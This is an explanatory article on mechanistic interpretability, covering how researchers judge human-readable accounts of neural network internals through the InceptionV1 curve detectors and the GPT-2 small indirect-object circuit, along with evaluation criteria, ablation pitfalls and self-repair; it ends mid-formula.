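# Judging informal human understanding of neural networks, and whether mechanistic interpretability can scale

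## What mechanistic interpretability is, and what informal understanding of a model means

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs improve, rather than writing the arithmetic by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Researchers can also study a network from outside, by giving it inputs and recording the answers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likens that approach to behavioural psychology and traces the mechanistic one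 to neuroscience.

Researchers in the field usually present their results as prose and diagrams that describe, for example, how some parts of a network detect one thing and other parts combine it with another. A reader gains an understanding of the network by following this account and finding that it makes sense. That understanding is informal because no formal rule exists for checking the account against the network.

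### Weights, activations and layers

The numbers that training adjusts are the network's parameters, and most of them are weights. A weight sets how strongly one part of the network influences another, and it stays fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for every input. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products, and in many networks turns a negative total into zero:

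activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant, also learned in training. A neuron fires when the total exceeds zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input, so an image network takes in pixels and, many layers later, outputs a label such as "beagle".

Most language models have a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. A block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their output to the running list without overwriting it, so Barez and colleagues can write the list after layer ℓ as a sum:

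h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

The term h₀ stands for the numbers that initially represent the tokens, and the formula omits some rescaling steps. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what a single head or MLP contributed to it.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents in its activations. Networks would be easier to understand if each neuron represented one feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many neurons like this in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated features. For example, neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and the researchers could find no subtle property that the three share. Polysemantic neurons make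 circuits hard to understand because if two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 different relationships.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, is superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded cleanly to cars. In the next layer, the car feature was spread across several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs fewer neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

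If features do not line up with neurons, researchers need another unit to study. Many use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons, and each α is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Training pushes almost every α to zero, so only a few directions are active at a time, and a person can inspect those instead of neurons. Sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from language models. Many of these are more specific than single neurons, though Barez and colleagues warn that many may have no causal role in the model.

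A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They test the claim by interfering with those parts. Ablation removes a part's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces a part's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, a researcher could run an image network on a picture of a curve, save one neuron's activation, insert it into a run on a picture of a straight line, and see whether later layers respond as they would to a curve.

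### Manual circuit analysis, step by step

In manual circuit analysis, a person chooses a behaviour, finds the parts of the network that matter to it, looks at what activates them, proposes a role for each, tests the proposal and writes up the explanation. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are among the most closely studied examples.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose to study curves in *Curve Detectors* partly for tactical reasons. Many researchers doubted that neurons inside image networks had meanings at all, but the field already accepted that edge detectors existed, and curve detectors are just one step beyond those. Artificial curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, which makes it possible to follow every connection back to the input.

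In 2018 Chris Olah noticed by eye that certain neurons all responded to curves, each at a different angle. The study focused on ten of these neurons in layer 3b, called the late curve detectors, and on cruder versions in the previous layer, called the early curve detectors. In a language model, the input that most activates a neuron is not a picture that people can recognise at a glance, so researchers more often locate parts by ablation or patching.

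The team then examined what makes these neurons fire. They used feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts its pixels to maximise a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, this reliably produced curves. They also collected real photographs that activate the neurons. The neuron they studied most closely, 3b:379, fires in 11% of cases across the dataset. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so a researcher who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector.

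Olah and colleagues based the proposed role on the weights as well as the images. InceptionV1 applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, and the grid linking one early curve detector to one late detector is five by five. When they plotted the 25 weights for two detectors of the same orientation, the large positive weights lay along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. They interpreted this as an algorithm in which the late detector fires when early detectors have found short pieces of curve at successive points along an arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect to the same arc with negative weights, so they suppress the late detector when the curve bends the wrong way.

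To test their account, the researchers drew artificial curves of many radii and angles, some of which pushed the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation. They rotated photographs and saw one neuron stop firing as the next in the family started. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, and his labels matched different ranges of activation. The team checked that neurons in later layers used the curve detectors for shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. They also set the weights of a small network by hand according to their account. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-set neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

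The written account then fits in two sentences. Late curve detectors add up the responses of early curve detectors along an arc and subtract those of detectors with the opposite orientation. Each one covers a narrow range of angles, and together they cover the full circle.

### What the curve account takes for granted

This work is unusually thorough, but it still depends on assumptions that nobody has fully checked. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical alternatives to explanations in ordinary language, uses the curve circuit to illustrate one such assumption in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The grid of weights between an early curve detector and the late one is not enough to guarantee how the late detector behaves when the early one fires. Some other neuron, an "anti-early curve detector", might fire on the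 same inputs and cancel the effect. Researchers assume that no such neuron exists because nobody has pointed one out. ARC considers that a reasonable default, but unlike a proof, it is open to revision.

The original papers have other gaps. Olah and colleagues acknowledge a long tail of smaller weights whose role they do not understand. The weights they plotted are also a simplification, because the real connection passes through an intermediate stage. Multiplying the two sets of weights together skips one of the steps at which negative totals become zero.

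Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation in the hand-labelled images by how often it occurs, which gives a rough measure of how much that level contributes to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of 3b:379's average output. They attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Their visualisations of which earlier features had excited the neuron give this some support, because many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves. But those visualisations come from the neuron's own inputs and weights, so they are weaker evidence than a second person's labels would have been.

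The short account, that the neurons "detect curves", also doesn't predict two of the experimental results. The neurons respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve as well, and the paper lists several possible reasons without favouring one. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve can shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

### Three claims that a reader can confuse

A sentence such as "these neurons detect curves for the network" can express claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the neurons matter, meaning that removing them changes something downstream. Ablation can establish this without showing what the neurons do. For example, if silencing neuron 3b:379 weakened the circle detectors in the next layer, the neuron could still be detecting curves, clocks or any other round thing.

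Showing that a part has the stated role takes more evidence, so Cammarata and colleagues divided their claim into pieces. They argued that curves themselves, rather than something that tends to accompany them, make the neurons fire; that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no important second function; and that as a family they cover every orientation. Drawn curves settle the clock problem, since a bare arc on a plain background contains no clock and still excites the neuron. Other cases depend on judgement. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call neuron 4a:406, one layer later, a detector of tilted circles, because its photographs show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. It can also look like a detector of upward curves with odd secondary responses, and they present it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

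The hardest thing to establish is that the account covers the whole behaviour. Every part in a diagram can matter and have the role the diagram gives it, while parts left out of the diagram produce much of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of a researcher who finds that a certain MLP in a language model retrieves facts about Paris. The finding may be correct, but several other pathways may supply the same facts. For the curve detectors, the hand-built network comes closest to testing coverage, because the copy should behave differently from the original if the account left out anything important. However, the test covers only the drawn curves on which the team compared the two, and a copy could produce similar outputs in a different way.

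### How to judge an account, and how far the method can go

This example raises two questions. The first is how to tell whether such an account is right. In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that "there isn't a shared sense of how to evaluate work in interpretability". Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted studies with users. Olah and colleagues proposed treating claims about circuits as claims in natural science, so someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. Researchers have since proposed several criteria, but they still disagree. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a later post that accompanied a collection of very small networks, attributes the lack of work on fully understanding such networks partly to confusion over what "explanation" and "full understanding" mean.

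The other question is whether people can extend this method to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. They did not find this discouraging, because they had understood the basics at first glance and spent the remaining time on detail. That is reassuring if the basics are enough for the purpose, but much less so if the purpose is to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour, which could depend on the detail. The networks in the *AlgZoo* collection have only 8 to 1,408 parameters, and ARC offers them as hard test cases for complete understanding. Long outputs add another difficulty. Most current methods for finding circuits in language models explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues note, while the behaviours that people worry about can unfold over thousands of tokens.

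## Proposed criteria for a good explanation, and why researchers do not agree on them

Four criteria recur in proposals for judging explanations of a neural network's behaviour. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches the computation the network performs. Completeness is how fully it covers what the network uses to produce the behaviour. Minimality means that it contains no parts the behaviour does not need. Comprehensibility is how well a person can follow the explanation and use it, for example to predict what the network will do on a new input.

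Two extreme accounts show how these criteria conflict. One is a complete record of a network's weights and every activation it computes for a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this the "straightforward explanation". It is perfectly faithful, and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But a person learns almost nothing from it, because it is as long as the computation and treats every input separately. The other is a sentence such as "these neurons detect curves", which anyone can understand but which leaves a good part of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Covering the rest would make the sentence longer and harder to use.

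Kevin Wang and colleagues defined three of the criteria mathematically in 2023, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate those definitions. Let M be the whole model, C the proposed circuit, and F a score for how well a set of parts performs the behaviour. The symbol ∖ means "with these parts removed".

- Faithful: F(C) is close to F(M).
- Complete: for every set K of parts in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
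- Minimal: for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The tests remove sets K of components because networks often have backups. Suppose a model has two attention heads, A and B, and either can do the job alone. A circuit that contains only A performs as well as the model, so it is faithful. But if a researcher removes A from both, the model still works through B and the circuit fails, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B to the circuit fixes this. Removing A alone would then change nothing, so A would look unnecessary. The minimality test therefore allows the researcher to remove B first and then check whether removing A matters. The circuit fails without both heads, so A stays, and B stays for the same reason.

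Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a circuit cannot always satisfy all three criteria at once, and that finding good circuits takes so much computation that algorithms usually only approximate them. The three formulas also don't measure whether a person can understand the circuit, so one with ten thousand parts could satisfy them all and still be too complex for anyone to understand.

The word "faithful" is also ambiguous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the steps inside the model. For example, if one program multiplies numbers by repeated addition and another looks up the answer in a table, a description of repeated addition is behaviourally faithful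 to both but explanatorily faithful only to the first. Mechanistic interpretability aims at explanatory faithfulness, which is harder to measure. Under their definition, an explanation's intermediate values should closely match the model's activations at each layer, but an explanation in prose usually gives no such values.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

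A model-level explanation covers only the neural network. A language model produces only probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that adds a rule for choosing among those tokens, and perhaps a search tool or several cooperating models. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before its answer therefore explains the system, not the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this restriction has a drawback, because people deal with systems, and an explanation of one model may reveal little about a system in which many interact.

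An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist in the network. The claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic because there is no aether. An explanation that relied on a "feature" would fail in the same way if the feature were an artefact of the sparse autoencoder.

A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the causes from beginning to end without gaps. "Metals expand when heated" is a general law that does not explain how a metal rod gets longer. The mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and lengthens the rod. Correlations and statements of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", do not qualify. Even the curve detector account does not strictly meet the no-gaps condition, because nobody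 has explained the many small weights.

A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is not falsifiable, because it is compatible with any weather.

These conditions exclude many explanations, but a complete record of a model's weights and activations meets all four. It describes the model, refers to real quantities, has no gaps and makes exact predictions. Some other criterion is therefore needed to distinguish good explanations from merely valid ones.

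### Virtues from the philosophy of science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on four views of scientific explanation to collect what philosophers call explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish these virtues from the properties that researchers happen to value.

On the Bayesian view, an explanation E earns credit for the probability it gives to the observations x, together with how plausible it was beforehand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi split the logarithm of that probability into two parts:

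log P(x | E) = [log P(x₁ | E) + log P(x₂ | E) + …] + co-explanation

The terms in brackets measure how well E predicts each observation on its own. Co-explanation is what E gains by tying observations together. For example, the claim that ten neurons each detect curves at some angle predicts what each neuron does. Adding that they form a family covering the full circle also predicts that, as a photograph rotates, one neuron will start firing when its neighbour stops. Precision is another Bayesian virtue. "This neuron responds to round things" rules out much less than "this neuron responds to curves within a narrow range of angles", so the second claim is easier to refute and deserves more credit if it succeeds.

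The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on observations the researcher did not have when proposing it. Developers test a model in a similar way, using data it was not trained on.

The physicist David Deutsch adds that a good explanation should be hard to vary. In one Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but a storyteller could swap in other gods without changing any prediction. In the explanation from the tilt of the Earth's axis, every detail is needed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves the value of

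log(accuracy) − complexity

An edit that improves the fit must therefore improve it by more than the complexity it adds.

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanations should appeal to general laws, which is known as the nomological view. Circuit research does badly by this criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers seldom have a principle that predicts which circuits a network will contain, and that they usually study circuits one at a time, even when the circuits for related tasks share parts.

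No single virtue is enough to show that an explanation is good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work by Wojtowicz and DeDeo on conspiracy theories, which do unusually well on co-explanation because they link many odd facts through one hidden cause. But these theories fail on simplicity, because each fact that doesn't fit requires another addition to the theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, and the complete record of a network's computation fails all three.

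### Ranking two accounts of the same neuron

Ayonrinde and Jaburi developed the framework partly because two teams had proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, and both looked valid. A simpler case is neuron 3b:379, a curve detector that could be mistaken for a clock detector based on the photographs that activate it most.

The two accounts are about equally accurate on those photographs alone, and both are short, but every criterion that separates them favours the curve account. Drawn curves excite the neuron, although the clock account predicts little response. Someone could save the clock account by adding that the neuron also reacts to parts of clocks, but the addition is a sign that the account is easy to vary. The curve account is more precise, because it predicts which angles will excite the neuron. It also covers the neighbouring neurons, which would be a coincidence under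 the clock account.

The account "this neuron detects curves" is simpler than one that also includes the neuron's unexplained responses to perpendicular lines and to tiny changes in a drawn curve, but the longer account is more accurate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend finding the best available trade-offs, meaning accounts that nobody can make simpler without losing accuracy. Both accounts could qualify, and the virtues would then not rank one above the other.

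Researchers also disagree about how to measure simplicity. They can count the entities in an explanation, measure the length of its description in bits, or find the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and these measures can produce different rankings. The choice has practical effects for sparse autoencoders. Developers usually count how many features are active at a time, which rewards large dictionaries in which one concept splits into many narrow ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that measuring description length instead avoided this unwanted splitting, but they still regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question.

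The formulas are also less decisive than they look, because they require an explanation to assign probabilities to observations. "This neuron detects curves" doesn't specify how likely the neuron is to reach a given activation on a given image, so two people could translate it into different probabilities and get different scores.

Simpler explanations of neural networks may not be more likely to be true. Simplicity is a reasonable guide if training produces tidy algorithms, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some models memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, and a tidy account of such a model would be wrong. The field hopes that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi state as a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed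 if this conjecture is false, so anyone who doubts it has less reason to prefer the simpler account.

Even researchers who agree on the virtues can want different explanations. Someone who wants to make crude changes to a model's behaviour can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable to someone who has to guarantee its safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. Researchers also make different assumptions depending on their methods. Those who use a sparse autoencoder assume that features are directions in activation space and that few are active at once, but studying individual neurons doesn't require either assumption.

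### No answer key

Judging interpretability research is difficult, arguably above all because there is no ground truth. Developers can test an image classifier by comparing its labels with labels they already trust, whereas nobody has a trusted explanation to compare a new explanation with. A network's weights are available in full, but they are what needs explaining. Without a ground truth, it is tempting to accept an explanation once it makes sense to the people who proposed it. Plausibility is a poor test because it favours methods that explain simple mechanisms people readily grasp, while the mechanisms that matter for safety may be complicated or unfamiliar.

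*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, similarly argues that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. Some convincing interpretations later turned out to be false, and different methods have produced different explanations of the same phenomenon. The review proposes testing whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. A good explanation should predict how strongly a part will activate on new inputs, what will happen after an intervention, and where the model will fail. Researchers have often skipped these tests because they take a lot of time and mental effort.

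Sharkey and colleagues also trace the problem to the field's aims, finding no clear agreement on which goals to pursue, how to judge success or even how to define interpretability. The definitions in use imply different tests. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". An account that only a computer could use might satisfy only the first definition, and a readable algorithm that predicts well only on familiar inputs might satisfy only the second. Neither would meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition unless its steps also matched the network's own.

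Some critics object to making interpretability the goal. Sharkey and colleagues quote the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argues that fairness and safety problems may have solutions that involve no interpretation, so focusing on interpretability narrows the search too early. On this view, an explanation should be judged by how useful it is compared with methods that don't examine the model's internals.

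### Five dimensions instead of one standard

Barez and colleagues respond by asking researchers to report several kinds of evidence together. Their survey divides the evaluation of both methods and individual explanations into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores that a method gives to parts match the parts' real effects? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of interventions |
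| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which intervening on the parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased inputs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without the parts, and performance kept with only those parts |
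| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's ability to predict the model's behaviour |

Stability is the main addition to the older criteria. If training a sparse autoencoder twice from different random starting points gives two different sets of features, a researcher should hesitate to say that either set belongs to the model. The last dimension turns comprehensibility into something measurable:

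benefit of explanation = P(correct prediction with it) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term matters because people may predict a model's behaviour quite well without an explanation. If they are right 80% of the time unaided and 82% of the time after reading an explanation, it has added only two percentage points, even if they found it very clear.

Researchers also use the same terms for different criteria. In the table, "faithfulness" means the accuracy of importance scores. Wang and colleagues use it for whether a circuit reproduces the model's outputs, and for Ayonrinde and Jaburi it can mean a match between internal steps. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for the amount of behaviour explained, while Wang and colleagues test whether the circuit and the model react alike when they lose the same parts. If intervening on head A changed the output on every input, the circuit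 that contained only A would have full coverage by the measure in the table, but it would fail Wang and colleagues' test because it omits B.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their framework. They do not claim that their measures are the only correct ones, and they admit that thresholds for success may lack any theoretical basis. Evaluating all five dimensions could be impractical for large studies, and experiments with people are slow, expensive and subjective. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, or the reverse. Results can also depend on the task, so a method that works well for recalling facts may do badly on reasoning. They say that strong methods should do well on all five dimensions but give no rule for combining the scores, so the choice between a more complete explanation and a more stable one still depends on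 what the reader needs.

The framework is part of a wider push for common standards. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 papers by Lee, Orgad, Biderman and their respective colleagues as part of a call for falsifiable, reproducible claims and for research more useful in evaluating models and in other applications. They also cite a proposal by Lan and colleagues for a shared platform for tracking and auditing claims across papers. They consider these discussions, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues, still largely conceptual, and think the field needs concrete protocols and benchmarks.

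### The case for qualitative evidence

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of the AI company Anthropic defend informal judgement and argue that evidence doesn't have to begin with a score. They argue that structure in an observation is itself evidence for a hypothesis if that structure would be very unlikely were the hypothesis wrong. They note that early sciences made progress this way.

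The curve detectors make the argument concrete. If those neurons had nothing to do with curves, it would be a remarkable accident that the large weights between them trace a curve when plotted. Bayes' rule expresses the same reasoning, with H for the hypothesis and s for the structure:

odds of H after seeing s = odds of H before × P(s | H) / P(s | not H)

If an observation s is a hundred times more likely when hypothesis H is true than when it is false, seeing s changes even odds on H to 100 to 1. The observation is strong evidence even if nobody does this calculation, and a reader who looks at the plot makes a rough version of the judgement at once. A summary score might also hide what the plot shows, since a number for how much one neuron influences another would not include the shape of the connection.

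Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree. They accept that sciences begin with observation, and quote the writer Adam Shimi's remark that at the start of every science somebody is "just cataloguing rocks". But they worry about a field that never moves beyond cataloguing. A list of all the features in a model might resemble a list of all the beetles in a forest, compiled without learning how beetles evolve or interact.

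The more serious objection is cherry-picking. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often present carefully selected examples, or behaviours on which their method works well, without reporting failures or how much of the model the examples represent. This undermines the most important part of the argument from structure, the probability of seeing s if H is false. Suppose that a neuron unrelated to a concept has a 1 in 100 chance of looking as though it detects that concept. If a researcher chose one neuron in advance and it looked this way, that would be good evidence that it detects the concept. But a researcher who looks through 1,000 unrelated neurons should expect to find about ten that look this way. If a paper shows only the best one, readers can't tell whether it was chosen in advance or picked from the 1,000.

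This objection weakens some claims more than others. It does fairly little to weaken the claim that these ten neurons detect curves, because the drawn curves and the blind sorting of images provide evidence beyond a few attractive pictures. The claim that neural networks consist of circuits that people can understand is much weaker. The researchers chose curves partly for convenience, and success on an easy case is little evidence that people can understand an average neuron, let alone a difficult one.

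Striking structure can also support the wrong explanation. The clock photographs were structured too, but the network produced them only because clocks contain curves. Such structure is good evidence that something systematic is happening, but weaker evidence for any particular description of it.

Researchers can answer much of this criticism while keeping the benefits of qualitative work. They can choose neurons or features at random before looking at them, publish the ones that made no sense, and state how many they examined. They can also estimate P(s | not H) directly by applying the same procedure to random activations and counting how often a convincing pattern appears. Barez and colleagues list random activations among the baselines that many papers leave out.

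## Intervention tests: removing or replacing parts of a network

Researchers most often test an account of a network by removing (ablating) or replacing (patching) parts of the network. The standard example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* and devised formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality to test it.

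### The circuit for indirect object identification

The task is to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

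A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, carry out this procedure.

| Class | Heads | Stated role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
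| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to locate the first "John", and also signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if researchers remove the name movers |

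The team worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one head sends to a chosen later part with what it would send if the sentence contained three unrelated names. They held the other heads fixed, so any fall in the logit difference came from that one path. Three heads in the last layers directly raised the right name's logit, and the team called them name movers. Two other heads lowered it. The team then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and repeated the search from there.

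The team then gathered more evidence about what each class of head does. The name movers gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention. When the researchers passed names directly through these heads' weights, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads received the most detailed test. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads transmit both which name is repeated (a token signal) and where it first appeared (a position signal). They built sentences in which one signal or both were reversed, and inserted the heads' activations from those sentences into the normal run. A simple formula fits the results:

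logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × token signal

Each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the token signal is 0 when the name is unrelated. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model's output now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

The account also suggested a way to make the model fail. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model chose the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave a rate of 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

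### How the circuit scored on the three criteria

To run the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the activation of each head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three different names. This mean ablation keeps information that all the sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes information about which name is repeated. The researchers left every MLP in place. This is a large exception, because the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were removed, and the researchers did not explain what the MLPs contribute.

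The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. It also passed the minimality test, although the least important heads had effects of only around 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit's weak point was completeness. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both the circuit and the full model, the two behaved alike. The researchers then searched for sets whose removal would make the two diverge, building each set one head at a time. They found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

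The team also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its average was only 0.1 away from the model's, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But random removals were enough to show that it was incomplete.

### An average can hide opposite errors

Later work usually reports faithfulness as a normalised score:

score = (circuit − empty baseline) / (full model − empty baseline)

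The empty baseline is the performance that remains when researchers ablate everything they are testing. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than this baseline, and 1 means that its average equals the full model's. Each term is usually an average over many inputs, and averages can cancel. In this invented example the score is perfect:

| | Full model | Circuit | Empty baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
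| Logit difference on input 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit difference on input 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The score is (1.5 − 0) / (1.5 − 0) = 1, even though the circuit's value is 3 lower than the model's on the first input and 3 higher on the second. On the second input, the circuit picks the right name while the model picks the wrong one.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a similar problem in the indirect-object circuit. They tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, of which it got 884 wrong. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit had a normalised score of 0.956 and matched 99.5% of the model's correct choices, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors, giving the right name on the rest. Errors are so rare here that they barely affect an average, but the circuit would do little to explain why the model makes them.

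The score also depends on how researchers remove the other heads. For the same 26 heads, Zhang and colleagues got 0.956 by substituting averages, 0.644 by substituting activations from a sentence with three different names, and 0.906 by substituting constants trained to preserve the model's output. They cite 2024 work by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders as showing that a circuit's faithfulness depends greatly on the ablation method. A score therefore means little unless researchers also state the ablation method, the inputs used for replacements and the baseline.

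*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaces informal thresholds with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains superfluous parts. A published circuit that predicts argument names in Python documentation passed the test for superfluous parts. But removing 20% of the connections from two of the published circuits tested had little effect on how well they approximated the model, so those circuits could be smaller than the people who found them believed.

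### Other parts compensate for what is removed

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, less than they expected. Other heads had begun to supply the name. The team guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

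Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes ablation results hard to interpret. The 5% fall understates the importance of the name movers, which supply most of the answer in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda, who made the most systematic study of the problem, concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that much of the apparent repair comes from parts that oppose the removed signal all along. To test this, they changed the strength of the signal gradually instead of deleting it, and measured the contribution E of a later part:

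E = own + γλ

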